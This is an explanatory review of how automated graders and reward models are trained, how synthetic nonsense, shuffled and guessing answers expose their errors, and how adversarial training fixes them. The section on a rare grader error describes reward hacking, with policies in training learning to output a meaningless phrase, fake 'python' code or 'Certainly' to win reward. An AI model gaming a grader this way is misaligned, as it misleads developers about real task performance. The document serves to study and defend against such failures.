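# Synthetic corner cases for training robust automated graders, and how the cases that matter are found

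## How automated graders are trained and what a corner case is

An automated grader is a program that scores answers. Schools and examination boards use them to mark written work. AI developers use them to test and train language models, since a model can produce far more answers in an hour than any team of people could read. Many graders learn from ordinary answers that people have already scored, and they can score other ordinary answers very well. They are more likely to fail on answers unlike any they learned from. One school scoring system accepted a string of random letters, and some mathematics graders reject a correct answer because it ends in a full stop.

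Answers like these are corner cases. They are rare or absent in the grader's training data, and the grader is liable to score them wrongly. An obvious remedy is to create such answers on purpose, by hand or by program, label each with the right score, and train the grader on them too. These answers are synthetic, meaning that no test-taker gave them and no model produced them while attempting the task. Most of the difficulty is in finding the answers that the grader scores wrongly, because the number of possible strange answers is unlimited, a decent grader already scores most of them correctly, and the few errors barely change the usual accuracy figures.

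### What goes in and what comes out

A grader takes in a question and an answer. It often also takes in a reference answer (a known correct solution), a set of tests, or a rubric (a list of criteria a good answer should meet) to check the answer against. It outputs a verdict of right or wrong, a numerical score, or a preference between two answers.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes graders written as ordinary code from graders built on a language model, which are calibrated against human graders. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Language-model graders can handle free-form text, but they cost more and their results vary somewhat from run to run.

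Graders that decide whether an answer matches a known correct one are called verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups them by what they compare. Some extract the final answer and test whether it equals the reference answer, some run a submitted program against tests, and some are language models that read the answer beside the reference. A reward model is a learned grader whose scores are used to train another model. It usually gives one number per answer, but it can also be a language model that reads two answers and names the better one (*GRAM*, 2025).

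### Learning from labelled answers

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) used responses from 669 students at 25 high schools. For each category in the rubric, a human rater wrote 1 if the response addressed it and 0 if not. Two raters marked 130 of the responses independently and agreed closely (between 0.89 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers trained their graders on these labels, then tested them on answers to the same questions from 152 similar students two years later.

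When answers are labeled 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the grader typically outputs a probability *p* that the answer is correct, and training lowers a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. The penalty is −log *p* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. At *p* = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong.

Plenty of tasks have no correct answer to check against, and there the labels are usually comparisons. Somebody reads two answers and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives from the assumption that every answer has a hidden strength. The chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, and the chance depends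 only on the difference between the scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the answer that the judge chose and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that the judge would choose that answer is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the chance would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. Training would then push more than four times as hard to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the predicted chance or the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

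The loss is computed only on answers that occur in some pair, so training does not directly constrain the score of an answer unlike all of them. A grader's training distribution is the range of answers it learned from and how often each kind occurred. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces systematic failures to the limits of this distribution, since the examples people have labelled do not cover everything a model might write. A grader can also learn to reward the wrong feature from answers inside the distribution. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that in some preference data, judges more often preferred the longer answer. Length then predicts the label, and a reward model can lower its loss by scoring length, which does little harm until it has to grade a long, bad answer.

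### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, so a grader can have high overall accuracy and a high false positive rate if few of the answers it grades are wrong. For example, a grader that accepts everything, tested on 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, is 90% accurate with a false positive rate of 100%.

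Corner cases can cause false positives or false negatives. If a grader gives marks for random letters, that is a false positive. A false negative occurs when a checker compares answers character by character and rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is written as "1/2".

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without a human judge. She rewrote reference answers by rules that preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was provably a mistake. Four verifier set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, the default configuration of a widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Xin also tested wrong answers that were off by one, and three verifiers rejected them all. The fourth allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected all of these answers when the true value was below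 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards. Its false positive rate across both ranges averaged 16.0%.

Whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends a good deal on how it works. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One reward model in their survey was an exception to this pattern, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. A grader that had learned to reject everything unusual would have similar error rates, which is a reason to include odd but correct answers in the training data along with nonsensical ones.

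### A rare error and a policy that finds it

Suppose a developer tests a grader on 1,000 real answers, none of them nonsense, and it scores 970 correctly, an accuracy of 97%. The grader also accepts a certain meaningless phrase as a correct answer to 60% of questions. The test doesn't reveal this flaw because the phrase isn't among the 1,000 answers. Even if it had appeared once, the accuracy would have changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

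The developer now uses the grader to train a model, called the policy. The policy writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. This policy can solve 30% of the questions. If the grader rejects 3% of ordinary correct answers and accepts 3% of ordinary incorrect ones, real attempts receive an average reward of 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 0.31 per question. Submitting the phrase for every question raises the average to 0.60 but reduces the share of correct answers from 30% to zero. The phrase receives a higher average reward than real attempts until the policy can solve about 61% of the questions.

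This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. It looks like success on the developer's charts, since the average reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.60. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor working from the training record alone can tell whether the accepted answers are right, because the verdicts, and everything the training computes from them, would be identical either way. Telling the difference requires correctness labels from outside the record, which they call audits. Reading a handful of the submitted answers is one such audit, and anyone who did so would spot the phrase at once.

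*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error on its data but still yields a policy far worse than the best available. A grader's average error weights each answer by how often it occurs in the training distribution, and optimising a policy changes those frequencies. Lukas Fluri gives the condition in a post also titled *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*. If all the answers of some bad policy together make up less than a share ε of the training distribution, there exists a grader with average error no greater than ε for which that policy is optimal. A small enough error does guarantee a good policy, but the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer, which for free text is practically zero. Fluri calls this a worst-case result. It shows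 that such a grader can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the same question experimentally in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They added errors to a perfectly accurate checker for sums of decimal numbers, then trained small language models against it. The figures below are for one model with 1.7 billion parameters, tested on new sums after training.

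| Error added to the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

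A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little damage, because its errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. A checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word did far more. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving. When the word was "python", the policy began writing imitation code and filling in an arbitrary number as the output. False negatives mostly just slowed this model down, but a second, larger model fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random.

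In two further runs of the invented example, the policy did not learn the trick. In one, the checker accepted "python" only half the time, and the policy trained almost normally even though honest answers scored only about 20% at first, plausibly because they improved quickly enough to overtake the trick. In the other, a model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect. Whether a policy learns a trick therefore depends not only on how well the trick scores, but also on whether the policy ever produces the phrase and how fast it is learning the real task. Some policies do learn to exploit graders in real use. One policy trained against a language-model judge ended up submitting an empty opening phrase almost every time.

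Accuracy on ordinary answers, the figure developers usually publish, is weaker evidence of a good grader than it seems. Current graders do well on it. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, language models agreed with an engineer on individual rubric criteria 85–86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because both engineers saw the models' verdict wherever the models were unanimous. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard test of reward models, treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved a policy, and that accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training predicted that improvement much better. The answers being graded also change as models improve.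 Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them.

### The general recipe

Adversarial training is the usual response. The developer finds answers that fool the grader, labels them correctly, adds them to the training data and retrains the grader. The developer then tests the grader, and the test should include kinds of answer that the new training data did not contain. The search for answers that fool the grader is often called red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail so that developers can fix the failure.

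Bukharin and colleagues did this with preference pairs, using an answer that fooled the reward model as the rejected half and an ordinary good answer as the chosen half. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again for answers that fooled it. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. So few pairs can matter partly because the Bradley-Terry loss is large for a pair that the reward model ranks the wrong way round, which gives that pair a large effect on the scores during training.

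The value of such an effort depends partly on how the answers were found, because each method limits what can be found. People write down the tricks they can think of, while a program finds those its search favours, and either can miss an error that a policy later exploits.

Synthetic cases also differ in where the correct score comes from. Xin's rewrites are correct by construction. In other work, the label comes from a human rater or a second model, whose mistakes then pass into the grader. It can also come from an assumption that any answer so unusual must be bad, which is often right about nonsense but would be wrong about an odd but correct answer.

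Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, then tested it on many other alterations, such as typing errors and stray punctuation. On chat questions, those other alterations lowered a conventionally trained model's accuracy by 15.9 points and the new model's by 8.3, so the training carried over to changes it had not included. But accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Across all alterations, the accuracy gap between altered and unaltered answers narrowed by 7.4 points, and 3.1 of those points came from lower accuracy on unaltered answers.

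## Random letters and shuffled words in school short-answer scoring

A short-answer question asks a student for a few words or sentences, which are marked on content, not style or spelling. A grader therefore has to accept many versions of a correct answer. If the question is what pandas like to eat, "Pandas eat bamboo", "bamboo" and "Pendas are eating bambboo" all deserve the mark. *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this tolerance also leads graders to accept nonsense. It did, and one grader gave full marks to the string of letters in the title.

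The data came from ASAP-SAS, a public collection of high school students' answers to ten questions in science and English. Each question had 1,278 to 1,808 marked answers for training, and the top mark was 2 or 3. The examples below come from a question that asked students to explain how pandas in China resemble koalas in Australia and how both differ from pythons.

### Making answers that are certain to be wrong

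Most earlier attacks on language software changed a real text while keeping its meaning. Changing a correct answer that way would only produce another correct answer. This study needed answers that deserved zero, and it used seven kinds.

| Kind of answer | How the program makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Draws letters and spaces with equal probability | fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter |
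| Random words | Draws words from a general vocabulary with equal probability | footage flubbed birthplace parry's cicadas |
| Character n-grams | Strings together runs of one to five characters, common runs more often | ls if aust bearrom pre ma sameis |
| Word n-grams | Does the same with runs of one to five words | environment however pythons in australia because support their diet |
| List of nouns | Draws nouns from the question's reading material and students' answers | panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python America |
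| Shuffled answer | Puts the words of a correct answer in random order | bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need eat anything |
| GPT-2 text | Continues the first few words of a real answer with GPT-2, an early language model | So the panda has to eat bamboo to be able to consume bamboo |

The n-grams came from either the Brown Corpus, a million words of general English, or students' own answers to the question. Five lengths, two sources, and a choice of characters or words gave 20 methods, and the other five methods brought the total to 25. Ding and colleagues generated 1,000 answers by each method, 25,000 in all.

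Students are unlikely to hand in random letters, which served as a worst case that any grader should reject. The other kinds of synthetic answer are closer to real cheating, though none imitates it as directly as the guessing strategies that researchers simulated for a medical examination. The list of nouns resembles an answer from a student who hopes the grader counts keywords, and the GPT-2 text resembles an answer from a student who pastes in sentences from a web search.

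The generated answers had to be wrong. In a pilot, the researchers used an ordinary n-gram language model, which picks each word based on the words before it. It produced many answers with correct content, so they switched to drawing each run independently. They also restricted the lists to nouns to keep them from accidentally making sense, and did not train GPT-2 on the students' answers.

A zero label is very safe for random letters, but giving one to shuffled answers takes more judgement. "Bamboo Pandas eat like to" contains every word of a correct answer. Ding and colleagues hold that a grader should reject it, but a lenient teacher might work out what it means and give a mark. Shuffling also can't make a one-word answer wrong. Even so, the shuffled answers turned out to be the most useful ones for training.

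### What the graders accepted

The first of the two graders was feature-based. It checked which of 10,000 common character sequences and 10,000 common word sequences an answer contained, noted the answer's length, and used a standard classifier to turn these features into a mark. The character sequences made the grader tolerant of misspellings, since "bambboo" shares "bam" and "amb" with "bamboo". The second grader was a neural network that processed the answer as a sequence of words, using numerical representations of the words and their characters.

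The study used two measures. The adversarial rejection rate is the share of generated wrong answers that receive a mark of zero. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false positive rate on those answers, with any partial mark counting as acceptance. Quadratic weighted kappa measures how well the grader's marks agree with human marks on real answers, and it penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

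κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here O_ij is the number of answers that a human marked i and the grader marked j, E_ij is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated, and N is the number of possible marks. On a scale from 0 to 3, a disagreement of one mark has a weight of 1/9 and a disagreement of three marks has a weight of 1. If the total weighted disagreement is a quarter of that expected by chance, kappa is 0.75. Only real answers enter the formula, so giving full marks to random letters does not lower a grader's kappa.

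On average, the feature-based grader rejected about 77% of the generated nonsense answers, while the neural grader rejected only 53%. But the neural grader agreed more closely with human markers, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67, so a school using that usual standard would have chosen the grader that accepted more nonsense.

Both graders accepted more answers when the n-grams came from students' answers than when they came from general English. The feature-based grader did worst on shuffled answers, accepting up to 60% of them, presumably because they keep all the vocabulary of a correct answer.

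The graders did far worse on some questions than the averages suggest. The feature-based grader accepted more than 90% of the random character strings on question 2, in chemistry, and the neural grader did the same on question 10, in physics. Ding and colleagues traced the chemistry failure to pairs of letters. In the accepted strings with the highest marks, the top three features were "ns", "nv" and "kg". Correct answers probably contained "ns" in words such as "constant" and "nv" in "investigation", while "kg" is a unit a good answer might well need. These pairs predicted a good mark in the training data, so the grader gave credit for them anywhere, including in random strings, which contain a few of them by chance.

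### Removing features, adding answers and filtering

The researchers first added grammatical features to the feature-based grader, recording which words depend on which in a sentence, but the rejection rate rose by less than 2%. Removing features raised it much more. They took out character runs and single words, leaving only runs of two to five words and the answer's length. The grader then rejected every generated answer of most kinds, though it still accepted some (fewer than 40%) of those built from word runs. A string of random letters contains no familiar pair of neighbouring words, but neither does a correct answer with a spelling mistake in every second word, so the grader could wrongly reject that answer too.

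For adversarial training, the researchers added 1,000 answers made by one method to the training data, retrained the grader, and tested it on answers made by all the methods. Training on shuffled answers worked best. It improved the average rejection rate across all the generated test answers, including kinds absent from the new training data, and reduced agreement with human markers less than the other changes to the grader did.

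The likely reason is that a shuffled answer contains exactly the same words as an answer with good marks. Suppose "bamboo" occurs in 500 good answers and in 500 shuffled copies labelled zero. Neither the word nor the letter pairs inside it then predict the mark, so the grader has to rely on runs of words in their proper order. Once a letter pair such as "kg" counts for less on its own, random letters stop earning marks too. Training on random letters would probably teach the grader much less, because it could learn to reject them by their unusual letter combinations and still reward keywords.

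Shuffled answers also keep the original students' spelling mistakes. Mistakes then appear in both good answers and zero-mark answers, so the grader is unlikely to associate them with nonsense. But random strings consist almost entirely of non-words, so a grader trained on them could learn to treat any unfamiliar spelling as a sign of nonsense.

Adversarial training did not completely solve the problem, and the study reports these results only for the feature-based grader. The researchers tried removing the character representations from the neural grader, which was more vulnerable. This raised rejection by about 15% on some kinds of answer, but the grader remained highly vulnerable on most.

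The remaining remedy is to leave the grader unchanged and add a filter that holds back suspicious answers for a teacher to read. One filter held back any answer in which more than 86% of the words were missing from a spelling dictionary. It caught gibberish well but also held back about 3.6% of real answers. If ten of 1,000 answers were gibberish, the filter would hold back at most those ten, along with about 36 real answers. That is tolerable if a teacher reads them all, but unfair if the system automatically gives them zero. The filter also can't catch shuffled answers or lists of nouns, because they consist of real words.

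A second filter used a simple model of word frequencies, trained on the students' answers, and held back any answer to which the model assigned zero probability. It caught more of the generated answers but also held back over half of the real ones, because the training text was so small that it lacked many valid words.

### Nonsense and bad spelling

The grader recognises "bambboo" using the same kind of character runs that earned credit for "kg" in a random string. Any rule that rejects text for looking unlike English will therefore do the most harm to students who know the answer but spell badly, such as some students with dyslexia or those writing in a second language. Ding and colleagues warn that a grader has to balance accepting nonsense against rejecting real answers carefully to avoid discriminating against such groups.

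An average kappa can hide this harm, just as overall accuracy can hide a rare error. To detect it, a developer needs to measure the share of answers that the grader rejects in a separate set of correct but badly misspelt ones. The study measured how much each remedy harmed grading across all real answers. It found that training on shuffled answers did little harm overall, but this doesn't show that it does little harm to poor spellers.

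Two other systems deal with misspelling more directly. *Get IT Scored Using AutoSAS* (Kumar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a scoring system, trained on the same ten questions, that corrects spelling before it extracts features and so has less need for letter-level matching. Another approach is to add misspelt answers with correct labels to the training data. In *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026), a language model writes synthetic answers at each level of correctness, imitating a high school student under time pressure and including common typing and grammar mistakes in some of them. A second model then discards answers that don't follow the instructions. These answers can give a grader examples of bad spelling that still earns full marks, which labelled gibberish cannot.

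### Jumbled text in other scoring research

Kumar and colleagues had already trained AutoSAS on shuffled versions of highly marked answers, along with ten good answers to other questions, all given the lowest mark. They wanted to stop the system from rewarding answers just for containing the right keywords. But they put none of these answers in the test set, so AutoSAS's average kappa of 0.79 doesn't show whether the training worked. Ding and colleagues did test whether this kind of training works.

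Research on essays found similar weaknesses. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested five essay graders on text with additions, deletions and changes, and on generated nonsense essays. For one question marked out of 60, the graders' average marks for the nonsense essays ranged from 21.9 to 53. The researchers also had 200 people mark altered essays. When the sentences were in random order, 68.6% of these people lowered the mark and 14.5% raised it, so not all readers thought shuffling made an essay worse. Kabra and colleagues then used the average human deduction to label altered essays for adversarial training, and the graders improved only marginally. This may differ from the short-answer result partly because a small deduction is a much weaker training signal than a zero.

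Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, looked for the cause. Shuffling the sentences of an essay changed the scores of three neural graders by only 10%, 2% and 3%, and about half of the changed scores went up. Shuffling individual words had similar effects. The graders behaved as if word order didn't matter, even though one of them used BERT, a language model that represents word order. To detect such essays, Singla and colleagues trained GPT-2 on normal essays and flagged any essay to which it gave an unusually low probability. This separated shuffled and nonsense essays from normal ones almost perfectly. The method resembles the word-frequency filter that held back half of all real short answers, but GPT-2 takes word order into account and had already learned from a huge amount of text. Essays also give a detector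 far more words to work with than short answers do.

### Language models as graders

Many newer graders are language models that follow written instructions and need no training on marked answers. They know far more about English than a counter of letter pairs, which might help them spot nonsense. Still, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer scoring, reports that the scoring of student work has not improved as dramatically as results on other AI benchmarks.

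ELOQUENT, a set of shared tasks for testing language models, included an exam exercise in 2025. Graders received a source text, a question and an answer, and returned a mark from 0 to 100. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, Šindelář and Bojar (2025) tested two submitted graders and their own baseline. One submission, by Lutsai, Thér and colleagues (2025) in *ELOQUENT Sensemaking Task*, used the model Gemma-3-27b. The organisers shuffled the words of the answer in some items. In others, they replaced the source text with one of a different kind that did not support the answer. The average marks below combine the results for both changes.

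| Grader | Undamaged items | Damaged items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7b | 62.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano (baseline) | 65.5 | 13.3 |

The damaged items should have scored close to zero, but Mistral-7b gave them an average of 55.4. That average probably comes from a mix of zeros and full marks, rather than about half marks for every answer. Šindelář and Bojar noticed that graders with a 0–100 scale often used only the two ends, and the spread of Mistral-7b's marks is almost exactly what marks of only 0 and 100 would produce. This suggests that it hardly distinguished between damaged and undamaged items, giving full marks to about 55% of the former and 62% of the latter.

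*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, January 2026) reported a more encouraging result. The test used the model Qwen 2.5 72B to grade school science answers from the SciEntsBank collection, and replaced students' answers with fixed texts, such as a bare word, an admission of not knowing, praise for the answer's own quality, or an imitation of the scoring format. The model rejected over 90% of the replacements of each type. It wrongly accepted the bare word most often, with a false positive rate of 9.6%. In one such case, it praised the student for an explanation that appeared only in the reference answer.

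These results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways. A fixed text shares almost no words with a good answer, while a shuffled answer contains all of them, and in 2020 shuffled answers were already the hardest for the feature-based grader to reject. The science grader had a reference answer, whereas the ELOQUENT graders had to work out the correct answer from the source text. The science grader could also label an answer "irrelevant" or "non-domain" instead of choosing a number. The Qwen model was also considerably larger than Gemma-3-27b or Mistral-7b. Nobody gave shuffled answers to the science grader or fixed texts to the ELOQUENT graders, so we can't tell from the figures which difference mattered most. All four models are also weak by the standards of late 2026.

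Rejecting fixed texts is a fairly easy test. The same Qwen model often marked irrelevant answers from real students as partially correct. Such answers are usually sentences about science that use some of the expected vocabulary, so they resemble shuffled answers more than single words.

Misspelling is still a problem for language models too. When Deng and colleagues added typing errors to student answers, the model's accuracy fell measurably. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy the most, but some of the apparent drop came from faulty test answers. In one case the replacement program changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off" and kept the label "correct". The model rejected the new answer, and this counted as a mistake. If the researchers had trained the grader on such answers, it would have learned to mark wrong answers as correct.

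A teacher can still serve as the last check, as with the spelling filter of 2020, and disagreement between runs of a model or between graders is a new way to choose which answers the teacher reads. Deng and colleagues ran the model ten times on each answer and withheld the grade unless enough runs agreed. For simple correct-or-incorrect grading, a stricter threshold raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% but reduced the share of answers graded automatically from 98.2% to 85.6%. Šindelář and Bojar suggest comparing different graders instead. In their data, pairs of graders put 68–82% of ordinary answers in the same third of the scale, but only 47–57% of answers with shuffled words. This signal failed when the shuffled words were in the question, because two of the three pairs then agreed at least as often as they did on ordinary items.

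## Simulated guessing strategies in a medical examination

Examinees who don't know an answer are more likely to write something related to the question, hoping for the mark, than to type random letters. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated three such guessing strategies and tested them on ACTA, a short-answer grader developed at the US National Board of Medical Examiners. They then trained ACTA on the simulated answers. They also left each strategy out of the training in turn, which gives some idea of how ACTA would handle a strategy nobody had anticipated.

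### Copying the score of the most similar answer

Each question describes a patient and asks for something such as the most likely diagnosis. In one, a young man has tingling fingers and weakening legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy" are both correct. The study used 71 such questions and 36,735 real answers from 24,235 examinees. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) apparently describes the same set of questions. Answers could be at most 60 characters long. Four clinicians independently marked each answer, and three physicians settled disagreements.

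Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023), in *ACTA*, explain how the grader works. A language model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity *s* of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Training takes pairs of human-scored answers to the same question and lowers the following loss, where d = 1 − s:

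loss = d² if the two answers have the same score

loss = max(0, 0.5 − d)² if they have different scores

If a correct and an incorrect answer start with a similarity of 0.9, *d* is 0.1, the loss is 0.16, and training pushes the two apart until their similarity falls to 0.5. Training also pulls correct answers closer to each other, however differently students worded them, and does the same with incorrect answers.

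To grade a new answer, ACTA finds the most similar human-scored answer to the same question and copies its score. If the best match falls below a set similarity threshold, ACTA passes the new answer to a person without scoring it.

This works very well on real answers. ACTA's F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted, was 0.9845 out of 1. But the most similar answer may not mean the same thing as the student's answer. If a student wrote "Guillain-Barré syndrome or myasthenia gravis", the best match might well be "Guillain-Barré syndrome", and ACTA would give the mark. It would reject the list only if a wrong answer in its data were even more similar, which is unlikely if few students wrote lists.

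The threshold is the main protection against such matches. At a threshold of 0.95, Suen and colleagues' best-trained version left 172 of about 2,500 answers for people to mark. At 0.65 it left at most one, and F1 was still at least 0.95. But that test contained only ordinary answers, and the threshold matters most for unusual ones. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't report which threshold they used or how many simulated answers fell below it.

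### Three ways to guess

Baldwin and colleagues had already tried six strategies on a grader of this type in *The Vulnerability of AI-Based Scoring Systems to Gaming Strategies* (2025). According to Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, five of the six reused material from the question: random words, runs of words, medical terms, keywords picked by an expert, or a summary written by a language model. These five succeeded 6% to 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers of which only one was correct, succeeded 57% of the time.

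The new study reduced the six to three kinds.

| Kind of answer | How the researchers made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question words | Sampled words from the description of the patient, sometimes consecutive words or medical terms only | 14,657 |
| Case summary | Had ChatGPT summarise the description | 573 |
| Several answers | Combined a correct answer with plausible wrong ones | 584 |

The sample is a random 5% of the answers the three methods produced, because the full set was impractically large. For each examination question, it contains about 206 question-word answers but only about eight of each of the other kinds.

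Before adversarial training, ACTA accepted 6.1% of the question-word answers, 18.9% of the case summaries and 43.5% of the lists of several answers. This order is to be expected from the matching step, because a few words from the case seldom resemble a diagnosis, whereas every list contained a correct answer.

### Training on all three kinds, then on two

In the first experiment, the researchers added 70% of the simulated answers of each kind to the training data, labelled as incorrect, and tested ACTA on the rest. In the second, they trained on two kinds and tested on the held-out kind. They also fine-tuned four other language models that had been trained on medical or scientific text, and combined their predictions with ACTA's, either by majority vote or by ridge regression, which learns a weight for each model while keeping the weights small. The table gives the false positive rates.

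| Grader and training | Question words | Case summary | Several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTA, no simulated answers | 6.1% | 18.9% | 43.5% |
| ACTA, all three kinds | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| ACTA, tested kind held out | 6.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Majority vote, all three kinds | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Majority vote, tested kind held out | 5.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Ridge regression, all three kinds | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
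| Ridge regression, tested kind held out | 4.0% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

Training on all three kinds worked, unsurprisingly, since the same programs generated the training and test answers. The held-out results are more informative. ACTA's false positive rate on lists of several answers fell from 43.5% to 6.7% even without simulated lists in its training data, and its rate on case summaries fell almost as far without summaries in the training data as with them. Its rate on question words, however, rose slightly when they were held out, from 6.1% to 6.7%, although the first experiment had shown that there was room to reduce it.

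Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that "strong" training answers, the ones that fooled ACTA most often, transfer best to other strategies. Nor do they support the claim that including lists of several answers markedly improved results on the other two kinds. Training on lists and summaries, the two strong kinds, did not improve results on question words. The two held-out tests that went well both included question words, the weakest kind, in the training data.

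The number of simulated answers may explain this better than strength. At most 1,157 remained for training when question words were held out, against more than 15,000 in each of the other two tests. The question-word answers gave ACTA many wrong answers to match with any odd string of medical terms. Because ACTA was trained on two kinds together in each test, the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of strength. Training on one kind at a time, with equal numbers of each, would separate them.

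The ensembles helped less than they appear to in the table. When the models were trained on all three kinds, the test set held only about 175 lists, so the improvement from 4.1% to 3.5% is about one answer. Ridge regression clearly beat ACTA alone on held-out question words. On held-out lists, neither ensemble beat ACTA, probably because each of the four added models did worse on them, with false positive rates of 8.0% to 9.3%.

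### Labelling every simulated answer as wrong

The researchers labelled all 15,814 simulated answers incorrect without having anyone mark them. Three of these answers exactly matched real answers that people had marked correct, which the researchers judged to be a tolerable number of errors.

Three wrong labels are a negligible share of the data, but ACTA copies the score of a single neighbour, so the harm from each one depends on how many students give that answer. If a simulated copy of a common correct answer is labelled "incorrect", every student who writes that answer matches the mislabelled copy as perfectly as the correctly labelled one. The researchers had already found the three and could have deleted them.

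An exact-match search also misses simulated answers that are correct but worded differently. The labels for lists depend on the examination's rule that a correct answer combined with a wrong one earns nothing, so an examination that gave partial credit would need different labels.

A blanket label could also teach ACTA to reject real answers that resemble the simulated ones, such as a correct diagnosis followed by a detail from the case. The study reports no false negative rate for such answers. ACTA's F1 on real answers stayed at 0.98 in the held-out experiment, which is reassuring, but with about 10,900 real test answers, rounding to two decimal places could hide roughly a hundred extra errors. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues warn against penalising legitimate variation in language, especially among non-native speakers.

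### Language models have different weaknesses

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to score 100 simulated answers of each kind and 100 real ones. They tried three prompts and reported only the best, which gave the model the question and the answer but no examples of correct answers. GPT-4 accepted 11% of the question-word answers, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the lists. Its accuracy on real answers was 93%.

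With samples this small, one accepted list in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the results don't show that GPT-4 was better than the trained ACTA on lists. It did much better than the untrained ACTA, and its weaknesses were in the opposite order. GPT-4's explanations for its scores suggest why. When it accepted question words, it had often worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the examinee with it. For example, it accepted "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension" where the correct answer was a sleep study, because the symptoms suggested one.

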